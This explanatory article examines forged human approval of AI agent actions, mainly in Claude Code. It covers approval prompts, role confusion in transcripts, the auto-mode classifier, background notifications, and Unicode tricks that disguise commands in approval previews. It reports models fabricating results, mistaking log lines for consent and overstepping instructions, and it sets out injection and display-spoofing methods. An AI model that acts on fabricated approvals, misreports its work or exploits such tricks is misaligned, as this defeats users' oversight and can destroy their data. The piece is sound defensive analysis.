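# Forged Human Approval of AI Agent Actions

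## How an agent asks for approval, and what makes a yes a human decision

An AI agent is a language model that can act through ordinary software called a harness, which passes it messages, runs the commands it requests and returns the results. Because those commands can delete files, send email or spend money, many agent products ask a person for approval before running some of them. This request is called the approval prompt, and the person's yes is often the last check before the action takes effect.

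An approval is forged when something other than a person's decision is mistaken for that person's yes. It may be a line in the session history, an automatic notice, a stranger's reply in a group chat, or a real click on a prompt whose text misled the user. A forged approval need not be deliberate. An agent that misreads an innocent log line as permission has also acted on one.

### One deletion, step by step

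Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to rebuild a project from scratch, and the model's first step is to delete the `build` folder. Little is at stake, because the compiler can regenerate everything in the folder from the source code. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, documents its coding agent, Claude Code, in enough detail to trace such a request through it.

The model cannot delete anything itself. It emits a tool call, a structured request which, in the format of Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, carries an identifier, the name of a tool and an input. Here the tool would be Bash, which runs shell commands, and the input would be `rm -r build`. The folder is still there at this point. The harness now takes the call through six checks, which Anthropic lists in its permissions guide for developers:

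1. **Hooks.** These are small programs that the user or developer has installed. A hook can refuse the call. It can also return "allow", but the deny and ask rules below still apply.
2. **Deny rules.** A matching rule, for instance one against every `rm` command, ends the matter.
3. **Ask rules.** A matching rule sends the call straight to the last step, even in the mode that otherwise skips prompts.
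4. **Permission mode.** In accept-edits mode the harness runs `rm` on ordinary paths inside the working directory without asking, so the build folder would disappear here and nobody would see a prompt. In auto mode a classifier, which is a second model, decides on most actions. In the default mode the call moves on.
5. **Allow rules.** If an earlier rule already covers the command, it runs.
6. **The question.** Whatever remains goes out for a decision.

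In Claude Code's own terminal, the user decides through an approval prompt. Anthropic's example shows a one-line description ("Run the test suite"), the command `npm test`, the question "Do you want to proceed?" and four answers. The user can say yes, say yes and stop being asked about commands of that pattern, say yes and switch to auto mode, or say no. After a plain yes, Claude Code runs the command. If the user says no and adds a comment, the model receives the comment as the reason and keeps working. In the main conversation, a no without a comment stops the turn.

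The "don't ask again" answer has the broadest effect. For a shell command, it saves a rule in the project's settings that still applies in later sessions, so one keypress can approve commands the model has not yet written. Claude Code offers this answer only when the prompt can show everything the rule would allow.

Developers who build their own applications on the same harness write the last step themselves, as a function called `canUseTool`. Anthropic explains that execution pauses, indefinitely if necessary, until the function returns "allow" or "deny". In the sample program, which creates and deletes a test file, the function prints the request and treats every answer except `y` as a refusal. That is a sensible default, but the function doesn't have to consult anyone. A developer could have it return "allow" after a timeout, or forward the question to a chat app and accept whatever comes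 back (an approval relay). The function can also change the input before the tool runs, a feature meant for jobs such as cleaning up a file path. If it does so after a person has reviewed the request, the harness runs a command that the person did not approve.

### How common the prompts are, and how they differ

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined the public documentation of 21 production agent systems as of April 2026, along with 59 academic papers and 26 security plugins. They count runtime approval, meaning any mechanism that pauses the agent so that a person can decide, in 15 of the 21 systems. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) repeat the figure in *Approve What, Exactly?* The figure is slightly uncertain because Wang, Li and Tian's detailed table of approval mechanisms seems to name only 13 production systems.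 On either count, most of the products ask for approval at least sometimes, though the counts don't show how often they ask or whether the prompts are on by default.

Wang and colleagues also write that no deployed system relies on a language model alone to judge whether an action is safe. Claude Code's auto mode fits that claim badly, because for many actions all the person did was choose the mode.

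The survey sorts approval mechanisms along six lines:

| Aspect | Forms that Wang and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| What the person approves | One command; a batch of actions; a plan; a file change shown as a comparison; a wider permission |
| How far one yes reaches | One command; one tool call; one plan; the whole session; a reach that depends on estimated risk |
| What triggers the prompt | Any action; a step outside a sandbox (a closed-off environment); high estimated risk; a known dangerous pattern; the user's own rules; low confidence on the agent's part |
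| Which answers are on offer | Yes or no; yes or no with memory; approve, edit or reject; graded levels; approval with comments |
| How the product asks less often | Remembered approvals; automatic approval inside a sandbox; risk screening; plan approval; session-wide grants; no prompts at all |
| What the person sees | A bare question; the raw command; the command with its risk explained; a comparison of files; an abstract plan; a summary that expands |

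The last row matters a great deal for forged approval. According to the survey, ChatGPT Actions and Manus (a general-purpose agent) ask "Allow this action?" with no context, so the person has to guess what they are approving. Claude Code shows the raw command by default, which is enough for people who read shell commands but not for most others. The most informative displays, file comparisons and plans, come with the less common kinds of approval.

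There is pressure to ask for approval less often. Wang and colleagues note that a single request to reorganise a login module can set off dozens of prompts, and they cite Anthropic's figure that automatic approval inside a sandbox cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%. But each of these ways to reduce prompts moves the human decision further from the action. When the harness deletes the build folder under a rule from last month, the person's decision came earlier and was more general.

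### Who is speaking in the transcript

The model takes no part in those six checks. It works from the transcript, the stored sequence of messages, tool calls and results from the session. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the model's entire input as one continuous stream of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Role labels mark each part of the stream as coming from the system (the developer's standing instructions), the user, the model or a tool. The labels also set an order of authority, in which system instructions outrank the user's and the model should treat a tool's output as information, never as commands.

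A "user" label does not prove that a person typed the text. In Claude's programming interface, the harness returns the result of a tool call in a message with the role "user". Anthropic notes that some other interfaces have a separate "tool" role. If `rm` fails because another program has a file open, the error message therefore arrives under the same role as the programmer's own words. A type field inside the message identifies it as a tool result, and software can check that field exactly. The harness may also add its own task notifications to the same stream, for example when a background job ends or a scheduled task starts.

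The model is much worse than software at keeping these sources apart. Prompt injection is text in a web page, file or tool result that a model follows as if it were an instruction. Ye and colleagues trace it to how models identify roles. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role labels, then trained simple classifiers to tell the labels apart from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were identical, the classifiers could learn only the label's effect on those activations. When the researchers then tested text that imitated a role other than its labelled one, the classifiers classified it as the imitated role, because style and word choice affected the activations more than the label did.

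In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate also rose with the measured confusion, from 2% where confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. The main tests used OpenAI models from 2025, so those rates may not hold for current models. But agents still use the arrangement behind those rates, in which trusted and untrusted text arrive in one stream with labels that the model may not follow.

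This means an agent can treat a sentence as the user's approval just because it sounds like one. A natural remedy is provenance, a record of where each message came from. The record is kept separate from the message's content, and the software that reads it ignores how the message sounds.

### Belief and record

"The agent had approval" can therefore mean either that the model believes, from reading the transcript, that somebody agreed, or that the harness has a record of its permission check ending in "allow". For Claude Code, Anthropic says the harness's check governs. The rules are "enforced by Claude Code, not by the model", and instructions in the conversation affect what the model attempts but not what the harness permits.

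The model's judgment about whether it may delete the build folder can differ from the harness's permission rules. If the programmer types "fine, delete it" in the conversation, the model correctly treats that as permission, but in the default mode the harness still prompts her, and she has to press a key to confirm. The mismatch is worse if she works in accept-edits mode but has told the agent to check with her before it deletes anything. The harness has no rule to that effect and will run `rm` inside the project without a prompt, so the folder is protected only if the model follows her instruction. If the model mistakes a line in the transcript, such as an automatic notification, for her consent, that protection is gone. An ask rule for `rm` would have made the harness prompt her before running the command.

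If a model wrongly treats an action as approved, the harm is limited as long as the harness independently asks a person. The model's error determines whether the action goes ahead when the harness leaves the question of approval to the model, or when the "approval" was only ever a sentence in a chat.

### Four questions

Four questions decide whether a recorded yes was a human decision about the action that ran:

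- Did a person answer?
- Was it the right person?
- Did the prompt show the real action?
- Did that same action run?

Whether an approval is forged depends partly on how it is recorded. If a classifier approves the deletion in auto mode and the record lists the classifier as the approver, nobody has forged anything. The same is true of a saved rule. It is forgery when the model treats either kind of approval, or a mere notification, as a person's new consent, or when the log records it that way.

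The right person is whoever has the authority to permit the action, normally the agent's owner or someone the owner has named. Someone else is unlikely to answer a prompt at the programmer's own terminal. But when the agent asks for a "reply yes to continue" in a shared chat channel, anyone who can post there can answer, as Kodathala and colleagues remark.

An approval prompt shows the real action if someone reading it would learn what is about to happen. Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, argues that coding agents fail here because the agent writes the description in its own approval dialog, so the person approves a summary. This isn't true of all coding agents, since Claude Code's prompt prints the command as well as a description. The worry is still well founded, because disclosures in 2025 and 2026 showed that approval prompts in several coding agents misdescribed the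 action. Trusted rendering addresses this directly by using software that the agent cannot influence to build the prompt from the actual action.

Even if an approval prompt is truthful, the action that follows can be different. The input may change after the person approves, the session may be resumed, or a second call may reuse the first call's approval. Binding prevents this by making an approval valid only for the exact action the person saw. If the programmer approved `rm -r build`, then `rm -r docs` needs separate approval.

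Kodathala and colleagues reduce much of this to one test: an approval protects an action only if a compromised agent cannot produce the approval and the approval commits to exactly the action that executes. The four questions cover the parts of that test separately because products tend to fail one part at a time. A signed approval from the wrong member of a chat group is worthless even if it commits to the exact action, and so is the owner's approval of a misleading summary.

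### Truthful prompts and bad decisions

Suppose the build folder also holds the only copy of last year's release. The prompt shows the command and names the folder, the programmer knows what is in it, and she says yes. She has made a mistake, perhaps a serious one, but her approval is genuine. Kodathala and colleagues exclude cases like this, where a person knowingly approves a harmful action shown truthfully, from their threat model. They concede that safety requires an approval the agent cannot fake, but that such an approval is not enough. Weng's mechanism similarly aims to guarantee that the display is faithful, not that people understand it. He leaves that question to later studies with human subjects.

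The line is less clear in practice. Someone who has answered forty prompts since lunch and presses yes on the next without reading it has still approved the action by all four questions, because the right person answered a truthful prompt and the harness ran what the prompt showed. If this counted as forgery, so would every careless decision. The remedy for carelessness is fewer and clearer prompts, while forgery calls for provenance, trusted rendering and binding. But a person who has stopped reading will not notice when a prompt stops being truthful, so carelessness can let a forgery through.

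## Claude Code's background notifications: stating that no human has spoken

A forged approval can also appear while the user is away, and Claude Code now does much of its work unattended. According to Anthropic's changelog (2026), subagents (helper agents that take on part of the main agent's task) have run in the background by default since 1 July 2026, and the main agent gets a notice when one finishes. Scheduled tasks start by themselves, as does work triggered by a webhook, a message that an outside service sends when something happens there. *What Claude Code Has Changed in the Past Two Months*, a commentary on the 58 releases between 21 May and 19 July 2026, counts 247 of 1,084 changelog entries as being about background work, scheduling and remote control.

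Each time, the harness adds a task notification to the transcript to inform the model of what happened. In July 2026 Anthropic began to include in these notifications a statement that no human input had occurred, which the model has no other sure way of knowing.

### How a notification becomes a yes

Suppose the programmer with the `build` folder is working in accept-edits mode, where the harness deletes files inside the project without asking her. She tells the agent to run the tests in the background and to ask her before it deletes anything. The agent starts the tests and asks whether it may delete `build` afterwards. While she is out getting coffee, the tests end, and the harness adds a notification to the transcript that the background job has finished and that the last line of its output is "Cleanup approved, continuing". A colleague wrote that line into the test script years ago, and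 it refers to some temporary files.

The model's question is now followed directly in its context by text containing the word "approved", where her answer would normally be. Nothing in the wording shows that a test script produced it. If the model mistakes the text for her answer, it requests `rm -r build`, and the harness runs the command.

With the July change, the same notification also includes a notice that it is automatic and that no human has given any input. The misleading log line is still there, but the transcript now makes clear that she has not replied, so the sensible next step for the model is to leave the folder alone and wait. The harness would still delete the folder if the model asked it to.

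Anthropic says the change is meant to prevent "fabricated in-transcript approvals" from being acted on. The word "fabricated" covers worse cases than an old log line. For example, a model that has worked alone for an hour may wrongly write in its own summary that the user agreed to the cleanup, and later read that summary as fact. Claude had certainly been making up results for background agents that hadn't finished. On 15 July Anthropic changed how the main agent reports on these agents, so that it waits for them to finish "instead of fabricating results".

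### Experiments on who wrote a text

Ye and colleagues, whose classifiers followed style over role labels, also ran a small test similar to the coffee-break case. They used the classifiers to measure how strongly gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, represented each token of a two-turn conversation about gardening as its own reasoning. With correct labels, the model's reasoning scored 85% on average, the user's text 3% and the model's replies 5%. With all the labels removed, the reasoning still scored 83%. When the researchers put the whole conversation under the user label, the reasoning again scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text.

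They also tested user-style text under the label for tool output, which is roughly comparable to a log line that sounds like a person. In three models, the classifiers rated such text as 79% to 88% user and 9% to 18% tool. These ratings measure a model's internal state, and a model can represent text as the user's and still not act on it. But the same ratings predicted the success of real injections.

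Ye and colleagues report that, besides style, a text's position affects which speaker the model attributes it to, as does a sentence stating that the text after it comes from the user. The July fix is also a statement about who is speaking, and it probably works for the same reason false ones do, because the model gives weight to such statements. A model influenced by the harness's statement may therefore also be influenced by a false one in a tool's output.

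The researchers distinguish two reasons why a model might resist injected text: it perceives the text's real source, or it recognises a pattern from training. Only the first carries over to new situations. The same question applies to the notifications. If Claude keeps waiting because it has learned what this particular sentence means, it may be protected only when the harness includes that sentence.

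A model can also fail to recognize its own writing. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) describes tests on 25 chat models for a "self-index", an internal mark that distinguishes the model's own messages from messages by others. Twelve of the 25 had none. In those twelve, predictions on the model's own messages differed from predictions on others' messages less than half as much as predictions on user and system messages differed from each other (a median ratio of 0.46). In models that had the mark, adding it to a user's message made the model claim that message as its own. The researchers did this by editing the model's internal state directly, which a notification cannot do. The missing mark matters here because a model with no firm record of which text is its own is poorly equipped to notice that it wrote "the user approved" itself.

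### Taking the user's authority away from machine messages

Anthropic began addressing the problem a month before the notifications changed, starting with messages that one Claude Code session sends to another. These messages used to carry the user's authority. If the programmer had refused a deletion in one window, the agent there could in principle have told the agent in a second window that she wanted the deletion, and the second agent would have had grounds to treat this as her request. Anthropic removed that authority in *v2.1.166*, released on 6 June 2026. Receiving sessions now refuse permission requests that another session passes on, and auto mode blocks them.

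Anthropic's *Message your other Claude Code sessions* sets out the current rules. Software enforces some of them. A message from another session cannot answer an open approval prompt, a command inside it arrives as plain text and never runs, and an action that needs a permission the receiving session lacks still triggers the ordinary prompt. Other rules are instructions that work only if the model follows them. Anthropic tells the receiving Claude never to change permission settings because another session asked, and tells the sending Claude never to ask another session for something its own session has blocked.

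The harness also decides whether a message reaches the model. By default, a session that asks for permissions accepts messages from other sessions, but holds a message for the user's approval if the sender reports that it skips permission prompts. A session that skips prompts holds every message unless the sender reports that it skips them too. The harness relies on the sending session's own report of its mode.

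The harness applies a stricter check to messages from a session's own child processes, such as a script it started. This check depends entirely on the message's provenance, not its wording. On Linux, the harness can use evidence from the operating system to establish which process sent the message, even if that process has exited. On macOS, it can do this only while the process is running, and otherwise relies on a secret token that it gave the session's children. On native Windows, the token is the only method. If neither method works, the harness treats the message as coming from an unknown sender.

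Two weeks later, Anthropic's notes for v2.1.183 (19 June 2026) described a bug in which the harness treated deliveries from scheduled tasks and webhooks as keyboard input. The harness now classifies them as task notifications, and in auto mode they "can no longer approve a pending action or set the session title". Before the fix, the harness had been naming sessions after these deliveries as if the user had typed them.

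Subagents needed a finer distinction, because a subagent that ignored the agent that launched it would be useless. Since 1 July, a subagent has treated that agent's messages as normal direction for its task, but "an agent's message is still never treated as the user's approval". *What Claude Code Has Changed in the Past Two Months* draws the general principle that assigning a task is different from approving an action, and that identical words should carry different permissions depending on their source. This seems right, since the main agent can tell a subagent to tidy the project but cannot consent to the loss of the programmer's files on her behalf.

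The statement in notifications followed on 8 July, in v2.1.205, which also added an auto mode rule against tampering with session transcript files. An agent with shell access might be able to edit these files, and an edited line could reappear as part of the session history. Truthful notifications would be of little help if the agent could change the rest of the transcript. The rule applies only in auto mode, and in other modes the files depend on the ordinary permission checks.

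Anthropic has not settled on one role label for text from the harness. On 3 July it stopped using the system role for mid-session harness reminders with Claude Sonnet 5. On 4 November it moved the text that a mod (a kind of add-on) attaches to the user's prompt from a system message into the user's turn. The user's turn can therefore still contain text the user didn't type, and something other than the role label has to mark it. Harmless system-generated updates have also caused the opposite error, false warnings of prompt injection, which Anthropic fixed in v2.1.207 (11 July).

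### What auto mode's classifier accepts as consent

Who wrote a text matters most in auto mode, where a second model, the classifier, reads the transcript and decides whether to approve actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code start in auto mode by default with v2.1.283 or later, so this applies to many users.

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the harness allows read-only tools, file edits inside the project, and actions covered by the user's narrower allow rules without sending them to the classifier. The classifier checks the remaining actions, such as most shell commands and web requests. It sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, because the harness strips out the agent's own prose, its descriptions of the tool calls, and all tool results.

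Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user implicitly approved the action earlier. It removes tool results because hostile text usually arrives there. A fabricated approval in either place never reaches the classifier. In the coffee-break example, the classifier would receive her instruction to ask first and then a request to delete `build`, with no reply from her in between. The "Cleanup approved" line would be missing, provided the harness had filed the notification correctly.

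That proviso explains why v2.1.183 mattered. The user's messages are the only prose the classifier receives, and it treats them as evidence of what the user wants. If the harness labels a webhook delivery as keyboard input, the delivery appears among those messages, the only place the classifier checks for consent. The classifier can hardly correct the error, because its input no longer shows where the message came from.

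The same problem arises inside a subagent, where the main agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message and every task therefore looks fully authorised. Anthropic therefore runs the classifier when the main agent delegates the task, while the task is still recognisable as the agent's own choice. When the subagent returns its results, a second check covers its whole history of actions and adds a warning if something looks wrong. On 15 June 2026 Anthropic closed a gap in the first check that had let a subagent request a blocked action without review. Since v2.1.222 the classifier has also reviewed each message between agents before delivery.

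The classifier checks each action against the rules for what to block, then the exceptions, then the user's intent. It treats whatever the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. "Clean up my branches" does not authorise a batch deletion, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question. Anthropic also tried other inputs. Adding the agent's prose and the tool results made the classifier do worse on a set of real cases in which Claude had overstepped. With only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

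If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the stripped transcript doesn't show the classifier whether the agent found the job's name in a query result or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation to gain resistance to injection.

The classifier can misjudge what a user has approved even when it correctly identifies the user's words. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, it wrongly blocked 0.4%. On 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions, it let 17% through. That is about nine cases, so the true rate could plausibly lie between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, the user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), which doesn't cover overwriting the branch's history, or had approved one similar action before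 but not this one. Anthropic calls what misleads the classifier "approval-shaped evidence", and in these cases a person had written it.

That classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic has since made Sonnet 5 the default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) also describes a test in which a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

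Anthropic produced these figures, and they support its own default. The testers were working in a study environment with nothing of theirs at risk, so people may do better on their own projects. The commands were also clearly dangerous, and recognising danger was already the classifier's strength. The experiment provides less evidence about whether the classifier has become better at judging which actions a genuine approval covers.

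### Recording consent when nobody answers

In all these cases, some text stood in for the user's answer, but Claude Code has also proceeded without any answer. Its question dialogs, which the agent opens through a tool called AskUserQuestion, used to continue by themselves after a while. Anthropic changed the default in v2.1.200, on 3 July 2026, so that the dialogs wait, though users can still opt into an idle timeout. Since May, Anthropic has told Claude to keep these multiple-choice questions for decisions it cannot make itself, so a dialog that continued by itself let the work proceed without a person's choice on a decision that needed one.

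A related change followed on 9 November. Applications that embed Claude Code can answer its permission checks. Claude Code now denies the call if such an application answers the check for a question dialog and sets an undocumented field called `afkTimeoutMs`. Judging by its name, the field seems to set a timeout for users who are away from the keyboard. The denial presumably stops the application from restoring, on the user's behalf, the behaviour that became optional in July.

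A more serious mistake affected settings that an organisation pushes to its members' machines. Claude Code was supposed to show a security consent dialog for these settings, but in non-interactive runs, the kind that scripts use, it skipped the dialog and permanently recorded the settings as consented to. A person who opened Claude Code later would apparently have found consent already on file. The false record came from the harness itself, not from a model's misreading. Anthropic fixed this in v2.1.207.

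Anthropic has since taken a different approach for Team and Enterprise accounts. As of 31 October, settings fetched from its servers apply without an approval prompt, and Claude Code refuses a stored copy that fails verification. Users lose their say over the settings, but the arrangement is more honest because the organisation imposes them without pretending that each member agreed.

Even an answer that a person did give can change before it reaches the model. The user's choice in a question dialog reaches the model as the result of a tool call, and in April 2026 Anthropic allowed hooks that run after a tool call to replace the output of any tool. Such a hook can remove passwords from a log, but it could also turn the user's "no" into a "yes". On 9 November Anthropic stopped hooks from replacing the user's answer, or the plan in the result of a plan review, in cloud sessions of Cowork, another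 of its agent products. Anyone who installs hooks elsewhere still has to trust them with the user's answers. Ten days earlier, also for Cowork cloud sessions, Anthropic had decided that in auto mode a hook's "allow" for a tool on an external server counts as no answer, which leaves the decision to the classifier or to an approval prompt.

The current defaults mostly treat silence as a reason to wait or to refuse:

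| What is waiting | What happens if no answer comes |
|---|---|
| A permission request in a developer's own `canUseTool` function | Execution pauses until the function returns |
| A question dialog | It waits, unless the user has turned on an idle timeout |
| A message from another session, held for approval by default | Claude Code drops it after five minutes, a limit the user can change |
| An auto mode action on which the server returns no verdict | Claude Code denies it |
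| An action that needs approval in a non-interactive run in Manual mode | Claude Code denies it, unless a rule, a hook or the developer's own code approves it |

The five-minute limit on held messages doesn't apply while a session is running in the background with no terminal attached. Once the user attaches a terminal, the dialog stays open for a full five minutes, so a message doesn't expire merely because nobody could have seen it.

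### What a sentence can guarantee, and what a permission check can

The notification adds a true statement to the transcript that no human has spoken, but this doesn't guarantee that the model will act correctly. Anthropic's release notes don't report how often models had acted on fabricated approvals or how much the statement reduced this. There is good reason to expect some effect, because models respond readily to statements about who wrote a text. But a text designed to claim the opposite could influence them for the same reason, so it would be unwise to rely on the notification against such a text.

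The sentence can also get lost in long sessions, when the harness has a model summarise the conversation to save space. In May, Anthropic began asking that model to preserve sensitive user instructions, but this is another written request to a model. If a summary kept "the user wants the folder cleaned up" and omitted "she has not yet replied", the agent would no longer have the information the notification supplied.

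A pending approval prompt is much stronger, because no sentence in the transcript can answer it, however official it sounds. But it still depends on the code that accepts and records the answer, and v2.1.207 fixed a case where that code recorded consent nobody had given. The prompt also doesn't ensure that the person pays attention, as the 1,053 testers showed. Users can even approve a plan by accident. In the terminal, Shift+Tab normally switches between permission modes, but Anthropic warns that pressing it at a plan approval prompt approves the plan.

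The largest limit is that the guarantee applies only where there is a permission prompt, and auto mode is meant to remove most of those prompts. For the actions auto mode handles, protection depends on the harness's code attributing each message to the right author, and then on the classifier's judgment. v2.1.183 made the attribution reliable for scheduled tasks and webhooks, but the classifier still misjudges some actions even when every message has the right author.

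Users can recover part of the stronger guarantee by putting an instruction in a rule instead of the conversation. An explicit ask rule forces a prompt even in auto mode. An ask rule for `rm` would have kept the programmer's folder intact until she returned and answered the prompt. Since 9 November, however, tool calls made by a mod raise no prompt, even under the user's own ask rules, though deny rules still apply to them.

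Many instructions can't be written as rules. The harness has no command pattern to match for "Ask me before you change how the login page works", and a rule that prompted for every edit would bring back the constant prompts that auto mode was built to stop. For such instructions, a truthful sentence in the notification may be the best protection available, and how well it works depends on the model that reads it.

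## Claude Code's approval previews: invisible, reordering and look-alike characters

Even when the right person answers an approval prompt, its text can mislead her into approving something she didn't intend. Much of that text comes from the agent. In `rm -r build`, for example, the model wrote the command, and the folder name may have come from a downloaded archive or a stranger's code. Some characters in such a name change how the line looks without changing which folder the command deletes.

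Claude Code can forward an approval prompt to a chat app, where the user sees a preview of the action and replies. *Main Updates in Claude Code v2.1.211* (Ishikawa, 2026), a release summary from Classmethod, a Japanese reseller of Anthropic's products, explains that Claude Code had been forwarding bidirectional overrides, zero-width characters and look-alike quotation marks unchanged. An action could therefore look like a different one on the user's phone. Anthropic fixed the problem in v2.1.211, released on 15 July 2026.

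### Four changes to the display

The earliest of Anthropic's 2026 display fixes addressed a trick that uses only ordinary characters. The shell ignores a line that begins with `#`, so a command can open with the comment `# list the files` and do something else on the next line. Since v2.1.113, released on 17 April, the transcript view has shown such commands in full, which closed what Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) calls a "UI-spoofing vector".

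The July fix changed two pieces of text that the harness sends to the chat app: a description of the action and a preview of the tool's input. Anthropic's *Channels reference* lists what has happened to both since v2.1.211:

- The harness neutralises direction overrides, invisible characters, and look-alikes of quotation marks and angle brackets.
- It reduces every run of whitespace to one space.
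- It sends up to 3,500 code points in full. (A code point is the number Unicode gives a character, written as U+ and a hexadecimal number.) For longer text it sends the start and the end, with a marker between them that gives the number of code points left out.

Older versions of Claude Code send the description unaltered and cut the input preview after 200 UTF-16 units (most characters take one unit, and most emoji take at least two). Anthropic therefore tells developers who build chat app connections to treat both texts as untrusted unless they control every copy of Claude Code that sends them.

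The prompt in the user's own terminal had a related weakness for three more weeks. Tabs or invisible characters could push part of a command out of view. Ishikawa (2026), in *Claude Code v2.1.223 Major Updates*, dates Anthropic's fix to 6 August and considers it most important for teams that rely on the prompt alone to decide whether a shell command may run.

On 30 October Anthropic added a stricter rule for Claude Code's list of recently blocked calls, where the user can choose to approve a call after all. Claude Code now refuses that approval if the user can't read the whole call, even when the only reason is that the terminal window is too short.

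### How the characters mislead a reader

These file and folder names are harmless, but each looks like something it isn't. A code such as `\u{202E}` stands for one invisible character.

| Kind of character | Stored name | What the reader sees |
|---|---|---|
| Bidirectional control (U+202E) | `photo_\u{202E}gpj.txt` | `photo_txt.jpg` |
| Zero-width character (U+200B) | `bui\u{200B}ld` | `build` |
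| Blank glyph (U+2800) | `notes.txt`, then 300 blanks, then `.bak` | `notes.txt` |
| Look-alike quotation mark (U+201D) | `build” (empty folder)` | `"build” (empty folder)"`, once the product has put it in quotation marks |

**Bidirectional controls.** Computers store text in reading order. Hebrew and Arabic run from right to left on the screen, so software has to work out a display order that differs from the stored one. Unicode's bidirectional algorithm, published as Unicode Standard Annex #9 (UAX #9), does this in roughly three steps:

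1. It picks a main direction for the paragraph, normally from the first letter that has a direction of its own.
2. It gives every character a level. Even levels run left to right and odd levels run right to left. In an English paragraph, Latin letters get level 0, Hebrew letters level 1, and a number inside Hebrew text level 2.
3. Starting from the highest level, it reverses every stretch of characters at that level or above, and works down to level 1.

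U+202E, the right-to-left override, puts everything after it on an odd level until a closing control or the end of the paragraph. In the photo example, it puts `gpj.txt` on level 1, and step 3 reverses it to `txt.jpg`. The operating system will treat the file as plain text, but its name appears to end in `.jpg`.

Unicode has twelve bidirectional controls, which have legitimate uses in text that mixes languages. In 2021, Boucher and Anderson showed in *Trojan Source* that such controls can make a reviewer see different code from what the compiler reads.

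Chat apps generally apply the algorithm, but many terminals don't, so an approval prompt that displays correctly in a computer's terminal can be misleading in a chat app on a phone.

**Zero-width characters.** U+200B, the zero-width space, marks a place where a line may break and takes up no room. `build` has five code points and `bui\u{200B}ld` has six, so the file system can hold both as separate folders. The `rm -r` commands for the two folders look identical in the prompt. If the second folder contains the programmer's notes, she can't tell whether the command she is approving would delete them.

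**Blank glyphs** take up space but show nothing. U+2800 is the Braille pattern with no raised dots, and U+3164 is a filler for Korean text. In a terminal 80 columns wide, 300 blanks fill almost four lines, so the `.bak` at the end of the name appears far below the part the user is reading, or outside the window. In the old chat preview, 200 of them would have used up the entire length limit. A whitespace filter misses both characters because Unicode classes U+2800 as a symbol and U+3164 as a letter.

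**Look-alike characters.** A product that puts untrusted text between quotation marks has to keep that text from closing the quotation, usually by putting a backslash before every straight quotation mark (U+0022) in it. This doesn't affect a curly closing mark (U+201D), which is a different character. Someone who reads `Delete "build” (empty folder)"?` will probably take `build` for the name and the rest for a note by Claude Code. Everything between the straight marks is actually the folder's name, and the folder may contain files; the only clue is the extra quotation mark at the end.

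Look-alike angle brackets, such as ‹ (U+2039) for <, cause the same problem in any product that uses brackets to separate parts of a message.

The Ukrainian letter і (U+0456) looks the same as a Latin i in most fonts, so swapping it in creates a third folder whose name reads as `build`. Anthropic's documented list for chat previews includes quotation marks and angle brackets but not letters, so according to that list, the name would reach the phone unmarked.

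### Delete or escape

A product can clean up a misleading name by deleting the troublesome characters or by escaping them, which means showing each as a visible code:

```
delete(text):
    for each character c in text:
        if c is not risky:     output c

escape(text):
    for each character c in text:
        if c is a backslash:   output two backslashes
        else if c is risky:    output "\u{" + code point of c + "}"
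        else:                  output c
```

Deletion deals well with reordering. Without its override, `photo_\u{202E}gpj.txt` appears as `photo_gpj.txt`, an odd name with the correct ending. It does nothing for the two folders, because it turns `bui\u{200B}ld` into `build` and so produces exactly the confusion that the zero-width space had caused. Escaping keeps them apart:

| Stored name | After deletion | After escaping |
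|---|---|---|
| `build` | `build` | `build` |
| `bui`, a zero-width space, `ld` | `build` | `bui\u{200B}ld` |
| `bui`, the eight visible characters `\u{200B}`, `ld` | `bui\u{200B}ld` | `bui\\u{200B}ld` |

The last row shows why `escape` doubles the backslash. A folder's actual name can contain a backslash followed by the letter u and a number in braces, and without the doubling it would look the same as the folder with the hidden character. With the doubling, the output can be read from the left as a series of ordinary characters, doubled backslashes and complete codes, each standing for exactly one original character. A program could therefore rebuild the stored name from the displayed one, so no two names can look the same when displayed.

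Kodathala and colleagues require approval prompts in general to display different actions differently. Their approval gateway puts values in quotation marks according to their type, so that the logical value `true` and the word "true" don't look alike, and an automated test checks for pairs of actions that share a display.

Claude Code's chat previews don't meet that requirement. Anthropic writes that the harness "neutralizes" the characters, which could mean deleting, replacing or escaping them, and only escaping would keep the two folders distinct. Even then, the treatment of whitespace would merge some names, since `my notes` with one space and `my  notes` with two arrive as the same text. The loss is small, because few people would notice a double space on a phone, but it makes the preview a reading aid rather than an exact copy.

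Since v2.1.234 the harness has replaced recognisable access keys in the previews with `[REDACTED]` to keep them out of chat logs, so two commands that differ only in those keys look the same. To limit what this hides, Anthropic has the harness leave any stretch of text containing shell syntax, path characters or URL characters unmasked, so the mask can't cover the command, the file or the destination. As a result, some secrets still appear in the previews, including private-key blocks and any key without a recognisable prefix.

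### Deciding which characters are risky

Both procedures depend on a test for "risky" characters, which can use a block-list or an allow-list. A block-list contains the bad characters. It needs an update whenever somebody finds another blank glyph, and a block-list built from the obvious categories would have missed U+2800. With an allow-list, the program shows only the listed characters as they are and escapes everything else, including characters that Unicode hasn't yet added. Kodathala and colleagues chose an allow-list of printable characters. Their gateway flags whatever it escapes and replaces a run of blank glyphs with a marker showing how many there were.

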